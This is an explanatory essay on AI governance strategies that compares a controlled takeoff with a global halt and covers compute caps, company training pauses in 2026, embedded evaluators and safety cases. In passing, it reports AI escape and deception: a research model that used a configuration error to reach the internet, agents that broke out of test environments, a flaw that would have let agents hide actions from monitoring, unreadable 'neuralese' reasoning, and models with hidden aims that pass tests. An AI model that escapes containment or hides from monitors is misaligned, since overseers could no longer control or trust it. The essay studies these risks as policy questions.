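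Transparency might also weaken the race. Companies compete for better algorithms because they can keep them to themselves, and they would gain much less from a discovery that every rival could copy at once. One example is "neuralese", a way for models to reason in a form that people cannot read. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, which helps them monitor what a model is doing, but each company has a motive to develop neuralese in case a competitor does. If everyone could see that nobody was working on it, that motive would largely disappear. One reader objected that being first would still be an advantage, because a company might earn a good deal from a new method before its rivals had put it to use.

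Those proposing full transparency concede two drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they could not hide the results. The leading companies and much of the American executive branch would also probably oppose full transparency. The METR researcher would welcome it but calls it "a very tall order", since it would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. Planned Obsolescence predicts a more limited system that relies on outside auditors, and warns that anything less than full transparency would make it harder to know whether the AIs are trustworthy.

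### Why the authors prefer progress through compute

The Consortium tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs, and regulators hold back new methods, because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a method once people know it. When methods do improve, the plan is to steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training exercises, or that work only with enormous amounts of compute. A covert project with few chips would gain little from either kind.

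Some past progress did depend heavily on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compare the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. In training runs of about 10^15 FLOP, switching to the transformer helped about as much as having 6 times the compute. At 10^17 FLOP, the gain was equivalent to 28 times the compute, and the experimenters' extrapolation to the scale of the original 2017 transformer gives about 91 times. A hundredfold increase in compute, from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, made the gain nearly five times larger. If other methods behaved like this one, a secret project with a hundredth of the legal projects' compute would get about a fifth of the benefit, which is still more than the authors would like.

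### The objection to publishing methods

Under this plan, anyone who discovers a dangerous method will publish it. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one participant predicted that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that controlling large data centres would then no longer help. The participant noted that the United States has for decades restricted what experts may publish about military radar and nuclear weapons, and proposed similar rules for AI. Only researchers with security clearance would know the advanced methods, and Chinese officials would work in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The proposal would drastically slow AI research, as the participant intended.

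Other readers raised related worries. One was that new techniques might turn models whose weights are already public into powerful ones. A commenter on the AI Futures Project scenario also thought publication was a poor choice because nobody can undo it, and people so unsure of the right policy should prefer plans they can amend later.

The authors admit that published algorithms will probably reach covert projects. But they think it would be extremely hard to keep algorithms secret from the most capable states, because researchers can remember the main ideas. They would rely mainly on preventing dangerous discoveries, by regulating research and removing the profit from it. One author added that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases, though he was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could limit the harm.

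Another participant noticed a weakness in the radar analogy. If Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could then run it in secret. They could keep the algorithm from everyone else, but they would still have to trust each other. The first participant accepted that this would be very bad news and hoped mainly for more time.

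A rough calculation shows why slowing research matters more than hiding it. Suppose better methods cut the necessary compute to a third each year, an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and a covert project gets only the progress that leaks. If research ran at full speed for five years under the tightest security, with a leak of 14 per cent, the project's chips would become about twice as effective. With a leak of 67 per cent, they would become about 40 times as effective. But if regulators also held algorithmic progress to a third of its normal speed, the 67 per cent leak would make them only about 3.4 times as effective. Whether publication is a tolerable risk or a serious one therefore depends on how well the Consortium can slow algorithmic research. The AI Futures Project lists whether it can do so as an open question, and says that governments might need to limit total compute if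 regulating algorithms proves unworkable.

### Fewer chips, freer algorithms

A staff member at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, would start with that limit. The staff member had worked on *AI 2040* for months but preferred either a long shutdown or a variant called "Plan A*". This variant keeps much of Plan A, but governments severely restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms advance. Algorithms would still advance more slowly than now, because researchers need chips for experiments. The staff member thought that in many scenarios this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

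The variant avoids an obvious weakness of Plan A, in which the world keeps building data centres on a vast scale. By Hamamoto's figures, the stock of AI chips grows from the equivalent of about 280 million H100s at the time of the first declarations to 60 billion in 2034. Tom Davidson, a researcher who criticised the plan, calls this "dry tinder", because developers could turn all those chips to frontier research at once if the agreement broke down. Plan A relies on deterrence to prevent this. Each side would build its new data centres where the other could seize them, and would destroy its own chips rather than let them be captured, so both sides would lose that compute if the deal collapsed. Its authors accept that a version that relied on limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

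Their best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8 times. A one-year takeoff would then last about six years. If the same relationship held for deeper cuts, governments would need to reduce compute roughly thirtyfold to stretch that year to 15, and eightyfold to stretch it to 30. The proponent's figures are therefore possible under this model, but only with far fewer chips than the industry has planned for.

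Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a compatible result by a different method in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They study AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Both this horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assume that spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, and derive that the horizon's growth must be proportional to the growth of compute, so in their model halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the horizon. However, the model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AIs keep improving their own methods at an accelerating rate without more chips, and this is the case where a limit on chips would help least.

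Fewer chips would also run fewer AI researchers. With a thirtieth of the chips, an AI workforce would do only a tenth as much work even if it had three times as long, unless better methods let each chip run more researchers. Plan A* therefore gives up much of the labour that makes a controlled takeoff attractive. It is better suited to people who think alignment mostly needs years of careful thought than to those counting on Alexander's billions of experts.

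Another reader suggested combining this idea with a shutdown. Governments would halt development for a long time, reduce the number of chips during the halt, and restart with so little compute that the takeoff could not go fast even if somebody broke the rules. The reader thought this would limit the takeoff's speed much more reliably than Plan A.

### The authors' own odds

The authors do not expect governments to adopt Plan A. According to Hamamoto, five of them put the chance of adoption at 3 to 15 per cent and the chance of a near-maximum-speed race at 25 to 50 per cent. Kokotajlo has already revised his adoption estimate, as he discussed on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

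Eli Lifland, another of the authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. He gave Plan A a 72 per cent chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42 per cent chance of leading to a great future. He gave Plan D, the race, 25 and 10 per cent. Even under Plan A, then, he sees a 28 per cent chance of a takeover. Lifland has very little confidence in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. He did not score Plan S, so his estimates do not compare a controlled takeoff with a shutdown.

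Plan A may be worth promoting even though it is unlikely to be adopted. By Lifland's figures, replacing a race with Plan A would cut the chance of a misaligned takeover by 47 percentage points. The authors put the chance of adoption at 3 to 15 per cent, so the expected reduction is about 1.4 to 7 points. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, also thinks an incomplete version would do some good, because verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves and governments could improve on a poor start.

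*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* answers a critic who works on policy at Google DeepMind. One commenter on it suggested that the central disagreement was whether superintelligence is a real prospect, and that almost everything else followed from that. According to thezvi, supporting Plan A also requires believing that alignment is hard enough that the world needs the plan, yet tractable enough that researchers can solve it before the agreement unravels.

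Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts the second condition. He expects humans working with AIs on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers and press ahead despite warning signs. He still calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. For that to work, the Consortium would have to be able to stop as well as slow down, and its members would have to recognise that a safety case had failed after years of profiting from the AIs that the safety case was supposed to justify.

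## Partial and ad hoc slowdowns

The AI Futures Project gives its own Plan A at most a 15 per cent chance of adoption, and governments that turned it down would probably refuse a shutdown as well. Some people therefore work on forms of restraint that need no worldwide agreement. A company can delay a training run, a government can hold back its own industry, and a group of allies can keep advanced chips from countries that refuse to cooperate. Supporters may not think these measures are sufficient, but they think a few extra months of safety work are worth having if nobody can get ten years.

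### Greenblatt's five levels

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) ranked strategies by the political will they require and the time they would give safety researchers. He later co-wrote *AI 2040*, which uses similar labels.

- Plan A: strong international cooperation gives researchers about ten years and allows a slow, controlled takeoff.
- Plan B: the US government secures a lead of one to three years and devotes it to safety work.
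- Plan C: the leading AI company spends its own lead of two to nine months on misalignment, then quickly hands further work over to AI systems, even if the arrangements are "janky".
- Plan D: the company as a whole is unwilling, but a small internal team with limited compute tries to get useful safety research out of the AIs and prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
- Plan E: almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the main task is to create political will.

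Plans B and C depend on a lead, meaning the time a developer could pause before its nearest rival caught up. A company six months ahead could pause for six months and be level with its rival when it resumed. It can use that lead only once, and a faster rival shortens it. No developer needs a lead under Plan A, because its rivals have slowed down too.

Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover range from 7 per cent under Plan A to 75 per cent under Plan E. Lifland, who worked on the same proposal as Greenblatt, later gave figures that imply 28 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent in a race. Both think that more will and more time would help a great deal, but Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence.

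The low odds of Plan A are not enough to justify Greenblatt's advice. Suppose some measure inside the companies would cut the risk of takeover in a race by five percentage points. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a race at 25 to 50 per cent, so the measure would lower the overall risk by about 1.3 to 2.5 points. In Lifland's figures, the risk of takeover is 47 points higher in a race than under Plan A. Campaigners could therefore achieve as much by making Plan A about three to five percentage points more likely and a race less likely by the same amount. Greenblatt's advice is right if that shift is harder to bring about than the measure inside the companies, but nobody has good evidence on which is harder.

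### A coalition that controls the chips

Allied states could aim for a slowdown broader than one company's delay but narrower than a worldwide treaty. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the Anthropic CEO's June 2026 policy essay as a case for an alliance of democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to shut out autocracies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wanted the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei also backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in the United States, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

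The coalition needs control over hardware because its lead is short. If the democracies slowed down and China did not, Chinese companies might catch up within the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment. Export controls could extend the lead. thezvi thinks it is already longer than Amodei suggests, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further once it had caught up.

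Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would make access to chips a reward for joining, with China as a founding member. Amodei, by contrast, would keep the controls on chips in place while negotiating, so China would get no relief from them in return for slowing down.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four variables: the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. Depending on the values of these variables, both players pause, both race, each would like to pause but fears the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

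According to the newspaper, Amodei's proposal assumes the last of these cases. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and a chip shortage does not make it more afraid. A shortage could still slow the laggard down, but the controls would have to work for as long as the slowdown lasted. The controls could also make China less willing to cooperate. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global governance.

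### From a slogan to a draft law

In September 2026 Amodei took up the phrase "pacing the frontier" and linked it to an employees' letter of that name. This gave the idea the support of a chief executive who could hold back a training run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the attack on Hugging Face had changed the situation. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of similarly misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

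Anthropic could take the first of Amodei's three steps, embedded evaluators, without anyone's permission. The second was harder because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies, so he asked for an antitrust waiver. The third, coordination with China, had four levels, which The New Indian Express says ranged from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The highest level is therefore close to a global shutdown.

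Critics on the left and right attacked the waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request for a waiver "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that costly rules would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers who could not afford to comply. An agreement between leading companies to release products more slowly could look much like a cartel, whatever its purpose.

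Amodei argues that regulating every American frontier company would work better than a voluntary agreement, because regulation would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises the law he outlined on 30 November. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it publicly. Government agencies or auditors licensed by them would test the models, and embedded evaluators would examine the companies' practices.

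The law would also slow recursive self-improvement directly. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. If a model reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

thezvi supports much of this but doubts that the risk assessments would have teeth. He cannot see how to specify a report that an unwilling company could not game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a Californian law, and keeps a separate one as its real policy. The power to block training would matter more than any report, since a regulator could use it against a company that had filled in every form.

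### What the companies held back

Without such a law, every delay in 2026 was a company's own decision. The main delays affected pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. RL comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

| What the company stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
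| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer 2026 | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead |
| OpenAI: RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs to flaws that its own tests had found |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January 2027 | Anthropic's own decision, due in January |

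OpenAI's two-week summer pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that smaller training runs continued while it gathered evidence. It also introduced a procedure for responding when its monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that the report is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This procedure may prove more valuable than the summer pause, but the monitoring is a lasting cost. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

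It did not prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

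On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI did not make them a condition for resuming its own training three days later.

OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that day, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, published two months later, lists no later release. Withholding a model from customers does less than a training pause, because the company can still use the model in its own research, and internal use drives recursive self-improvement.

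Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic has now also stopped general releases of new frontier models, although it had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months. The company said it wanted its six-week training delay to give it time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. The delay did not follow a particular incident. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from training and inference to safety and related work, and is moving more than a hundred others. Small-scale internal research continues.

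The company is also trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period in Amodei's draft law. If Anthropic has judged a new frontier model safe for internal use, staff may use it during those 14 days for safety and security research, but not to make the next model more capable. If a company trained a major new model every six months, 14 days would be about 8 per cent of the cycle, and the 60 to 90 days in the proposed law would be a third to a half. Research with older models could continue during the wait, so even the longer wait would slow progress by less than those fractions suggest.

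### Who checked

No outside body decided when any of these pauses could end. Two independent safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

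Embedded evaluators could close part of that gap, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them employee-like access. thezvi says the companies have granted less than that, partly to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. Such ties are a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose and pay the evaluators, though they do not show that an evaluator's findings are wrong.

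Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. An evaluator at an AI company can report a broken promise, which may embarrass the company, but cannot order it to stop a training run.

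President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures are voluntary, and none limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord might spread auditing to companies that had promised less than Anthropic, but a signatory that abandoned its commitments would face no legal consequence.

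### What the delays bought

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Anthropic's minimum delay is six weeks, still less than the two months at the low end of Greenblatt's range for Plan C. The companies used some of the time well. OpenAI found real escape routes before resuming, and Anthropic moved people into safety work who may stay there long after January. But it is much easier to repair security and reassign staff in a few weeks than to make progress on alignment.

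Faster development can quickly cancel such gains. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic has postponed only one stage of one model's training. Even if a company working at double speed stopped completely for six weeks, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it had the year before. It would have to stop for six months to return to its old annual pace.

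The companies also delayed at different times. OpenAI had resumed training about a month before Anthropic's postponement began, so neither had any assurance that its main rival would also wait. With rivals only a few months behind, a six-week delay by the leader alone could erase half its advantage or more. A joint delay of the same length would leave their relative positions unchanged, which is why Amodei wants a rule for the whole industry.

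So far, investors have not punished Anthropic for its restraint. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, less than two weeks after its stock market flotation raised $81 billion. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially as the essay announcing the delay also contained other commercial news. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the flotation. Anthropic will face a harder test if safety work is unfinished in January and a rival is about to release a better model.

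### A first step or a substitute

Both global strategies need governments that can monitor AI companies and stop a training run, an ability Carlsmith compares to brakes. The United States could hardly promise China that it would enforce a limit on companies it had no legal power to restrain. Amodei's draft law would create that power, and licensed auditors could later check compliance with an international agreement. Engineers would also gain practice at pausing large projects and restarting them safely.

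The measures of 2026 contribute less to a global regime than the draft law would. They left every decision to stop or restart with the companies, and the accord gave politicians a way to respond to public alarm without legislating. An alliance designed to keep China behind could make a later agreement harder, since China would have to trust the countries that had restricted its access to chips. Some partial measures could therefore take the place of a global regime by using up the political will for one.

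Amodei has not made clear which outcome he wants. The series of steps he proposed in September ended in a worldwide pause, but in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. A pause that bound everyone would address only the first. thezvi therefore asks him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. If he would, his smaller steps could prepare for either a shutdown or a controlled takeoff. Otherwise, they can lead only to some form of continued development, and people who believe a halt is necessary should not count on his support later.

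## Whether a halt is easier to write down as a rule

Governments that wanted to bind every developer would have to write a rule that officials could apply. Arnold argues that a rule for stopping is much simpler than a rule for going slowly. His argument runs as follows:

1. Both strategies begin with governments gathering and monitoring the chips, so neither has an advantage there.
2. The fair comparison is between a shutdown and a controlled takeoff that works. A regime that looks careful but approves dangerous systems does not count.
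3. A controlled takeoff that works must tell safe training runs from unsafe ones, or at least safer runs from less safe ones.
4. It must also resist capture by industry, and it must not decay into a bureaucracy whose officials know little about AI and use the agreement to hand out favours.
5. "No large training runs" asks officials for no judgement about safety and leaves them few favours to hand out.

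Arnold is not convinced that a working controlled takeoff is politically any easier to get than a shutdown. He also accepts that a badly run controlled takeoff might gain time just by slowing everything down, provided its supporters admit that this is their aim.

Arms control offers some support for numerical rules. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the displacement of warships. They argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over what vaguer language means.

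### One training run under two regimes

Suppose a company wants to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a general-purpose model with a new method that should make it better at AI research. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an official would check whether the process adjusts a model's parameters, whether it will use more than 10^24 FLOP, and whether an exception applies. The run is 500 times over the cap and serves no special purpose such as medicine, so the official can refuse it without predicting what the model could do. The draft also specifies how to count FLOP, so that a developer cannot lower the total by using a less precise number format.

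Under a controlled takeoff, the regulator has to decide much more:

1. Would the finished model stay below the current ceiling on capability?
2. Is the new method acceptable, given that other developers will learn it?
3. Has the company shown that the training itself is safe?
4. Could a thief, or the model, get the weights out of the data centre?
5. Which test results during the run should stop it, and who can give the order?
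6. May the company's staff use the finished model, and may they use it to build the next one?
7. May customers use it, and for what?
8. How far should the ceiling rise for the next run?

Most of these answers depend on what the model will be able to do, which nobody can reliably predict before training. The next applicant will bring a different model, so the regulator will have to start again.

Published designs for controlled development require similar judgements. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023), a national authority must approve the safety plan for any system trained with 10^26 FLOP or more. Authorities in every jurisdiction where people can use the system must also approve an assessment showing that its risk of major harm is below a permitted level. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a single government-led project would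 have to assess continuously whether it was on course to control systems more intelligent than humans, and be ready to change direction if it was not.

The AI Futures Project scenario shows how such a decision might go. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills while in use. This would be worth a great deal of money but would undermine every existing safety case, because those rely on studying a model before its release. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

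When a critic objected that this was no procedure at all, a co-author of the scenario replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure. The co-author also thought muddling through case by case, with all the research in view, would be a significant improvement on the present.

Under the draft treaty, the American and Chinese members of its council must agree on any change, and if they cannot, the existing rule stands. A controlled takeoff could use the same procedure and refuse every training run that either country opposed. That would make it safer, but either country could then halt development, and the regime would face constant commercial pressure to get around the veto.

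The contrast is weaker for a smaller run. If the company asked for 5 × 10^23 FLOP, below the cap but inside the monitored range, inspectors would have to review the run and decide in advance which small changes the company could make. The treaty's technical body could also pause the run if the model showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and somebody would have to decide what counted as worrisome. In this range, the halt works like a small version of controlled takeoff. However, wrongly approving a run would matter much less, since the model would probably be weaker than many already in use, at least until methods improved.

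### What a safety case would have to show

Answering the third question on the regulator's list requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to train or use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them to AI developers and regulators, partly because writing out the whole argument is a good way to find its weak points.

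A developer needs different safety arguments as its models improve. For a weak model, it can show that the model is unable to do serious harm. Once a model is strong enough to do harm, the developer must show that safeguards and monitoring would stop it. Plan A pauses in 2035, at about the last capability level where it expects this second argument to hold. Beyond that level, the developer has to show that the model would not try to do harm, but a capable model with hidden aims might give the same test results as an honest one.

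Aviation regulators can check a safety argument against a long record of flights and crashes, but AI regulators would have almost no record. Suppose they allowed a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe per training run. If n independent and similar runs have all gone well, we can be 95 per cent confident that the risk per run is below about 3/n. The regulators would therefore need about 3,000 runs without a catastrophe before the record alone supported their limit. Frontier runs are few, each differs from the last, and a single failure might be irreversible.

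Regulators would have to rely on the quality of the argument instead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* warns that nobody yet has a reliable way to assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and it found that regulators lacked the capacity to review safety cases. One commenter on *AI 2040* said that writing regulations that can distinguish good safety cases from bad ones is essentially an unsolved problem, and did not think the Plan A documents had solved it.

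The danger grows with the number of approvals. If regulators reviewed 20 dangerous proposals over a decade and had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance of at least one wrongful approval would be 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. A wrongful approval might not end in disaster, because the safeguards could still work. But another commenter doubted that dozens of companies would apply the best available safety techniques every time for years, and under Plan A a regulator would have to notice whenever one did not.

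### Capture and decay

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should be restraining. A controlled takeoff is especially vulnerable to this because it keeps a very rich industry in business and makes its income depend on official approval. The companies would also employ most of the people who understand the systems.

Plan A addresses this danger in its appendix on failure modes, which includes cases where the monitoring works but the people in charge explain away what it finds. In one, regulators defer too much to companies. In another, officials underestimate the risks in a safety case because they want to believe in their own success. In a third, a leader decides that the time has come to race ahead and dares the world to stop him.

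A reader of *AI 2040* imagined a less dramatic form of decay. An Indian company, with the approval of a lenient regulator, publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its model smoother to use. Academics write to the American AI safety institute to say that the model also seems slightly cleverer, although the standard tests don't detect a difference. The institute might easily miss this message, the only one that matters, because it is also dealing with complaints that a European model is biased, that a Brazilian one is too persuasive, and that a data centre in the ocean is harming fish.

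Supporters of Plan A would answer that nobody could hide a bad decision. Planned Obsolescence describes total research transparency as the main way the regime would decide its rules. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, transparency would also expose dangerous practices and make agreements easier to enforce. Transparency is a good safeguard against corruption, but it helps less when well-informed experts disagree, as they do in the story about continual learning.

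A halt would also give companies something to lobby for. Arnold concedes that some versions of a shutdown have the same problems, although the ban on large training runs would still apply as a backstop. The weak point is exceptions, because a company that could not train a general-purpose model might describe one as a system for drug discovery. Officials would then have to decide whether a model that reasons well about chemistry is too capable in other areas. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body can grant exceptions for activities that its director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes them. Article IV of the version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires a two-thirds majority of the Executive Council for an exception. The vote would be slower, but companies would have to persuade several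 governments before they could begin.

### Where a halt needs judgement

The ban on research is much harder to write down than the training cap. The draft restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It covers improvements to training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing power needed. An official would have to interpret each of these words, often before anyone knew what the research would find.

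Arnold's example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. It might help safety researchers discover that a model is deceiving its users, but it might also show developers why one design learns faster than another. He thinks people could make the same argument about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Banning both fields would stop some of the work the halt was meant to make time for, but if officials allowed both, some discoveries would probably make AI more capable.

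Even people working on the details of a halt have mostly left open which research to ban. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, catalogues 28 possible ways to check compliance but takes no position on what to prohibit. *The Closing Window* (2026) also leaves the exact scope to others. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists identifying and banning dangerous lines of research among the tasks a halt would involve. Supporters can therefore offer a precise rule for training but only an outline of one for research.

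To enforce the separate cap on further training of existing models, officials would need to add up successive runs on the same model. Otherwise, a developer could split one large upgrade into several small ones. Limits on training also don't cover ways of improving a model's results without changing its parameters, such as writing better prompts or giving it more time to work on each problem. The drafters count advances in the algorithms for running models as restricted research, so officials would again have to distinguish between using a model well and improving it.

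AI systems that can do research make that line more important. According to *The Closing Window*, restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI could automate their work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that the written specifications for models' behavior could forbid them from speeding up AI research. Someone would then have to decide whether a chatbot breaks that rule by finding a bug in a student's training code.

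These problems weaken the claim that a halt requires no judgement, but mistakes under a halt would usually do less harm than mistakes under a controlled takeoff. If officials wrongly permitted an interpretability project, capabilities might rise a little, but the training cap would still apply. Regulators in a controlled takeoff who accepted a bad safety case would be left with a dangerous system that already existed. The exception is a sudden discovery that lets people train powerful systems with very little compute, because the cap would not stop them.

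### What a fixed cap allows after five years

How much the research rules matter depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, then after five years the cap of 10^24 FLOP allows what took 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start (3^5 = 243). If research limits cut the exponential growth rate to a tenth, algorithms improve by only about 12 per cent a year, and the gain over five years is 3^0.5, or about 1.7-fold. Plan S aims for roughly this slowdown. The table gives the gain at different speeds and over longer periods.

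| Growth rate of algorithmic progress | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years | Gain after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rate (threefold a year) | 243 | 59,000 | 3.5 billion |
| Half | 16 | 243 | 59,000 |
| A quarter | 4 | 16 | 243 |
| A tenth | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |

The same calculation applies to small runs that need no permission. After five years at the full rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would achieve what took 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, more than twice the level the treaty originally banned.

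Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. After five years of progress at the full rate, they would have to cut it from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to keep its original effect, and 16 H100s could perform that much computation in three days. But any lasting change needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either country could block a lasting cut as well as a lasting increase.

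The threefold figure is a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on past progress, and the five-year gain is very sensitive to it. At fivefold a year, the gain would be 3,125-fold instead of 243-fold. AI systems that help with research might raise the rate. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled in a year. That estimate covers more than algorithms, but if AI help also doubled the exponential rate of algorithmic progress, the threefold annual gain would become ninefold, and the five-year gain about 59,000-fold.

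By capping training, a halt could also slow algorithmic progress, even without a ban on research. Past estimates of the rate of progress come from years when companies were also training ever larger models, and one commenter on *AI 2040* estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

This uncertainty may help explain why papers disagree about whether a halt needs research limits. *The Closing Window* says any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some. In one of the plans it reviews, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats them as a helpful extension that may not be needed to delay dangerous AI by decades. Without research limits, a delay of decades is plausible only if the cap itself greatly slows progress or governments also keep reducing the number of chips. Even if progress continued at a quarter of its historical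 rate, a fixed cap would be 243 times looser after twenty years.

### When the judgements return

Lifland prefers Plan A, but he concedes much of Arnold's point. He writes that the first phase of Plan S is simpler than Plan A and therefore harder to get wrong. He also thinks Plan A carries a higher risk that a misjudgement lets capabilities grow too fast and causes a catastrophe.

Lifland replies that anyone who wants to resume development eventually will need a regime that can make these judgements. A temporary halt would only postpone the eight questions about the company's training run. He accepts that the extra time, and a slower pace afterwards, should help regulators answer them.

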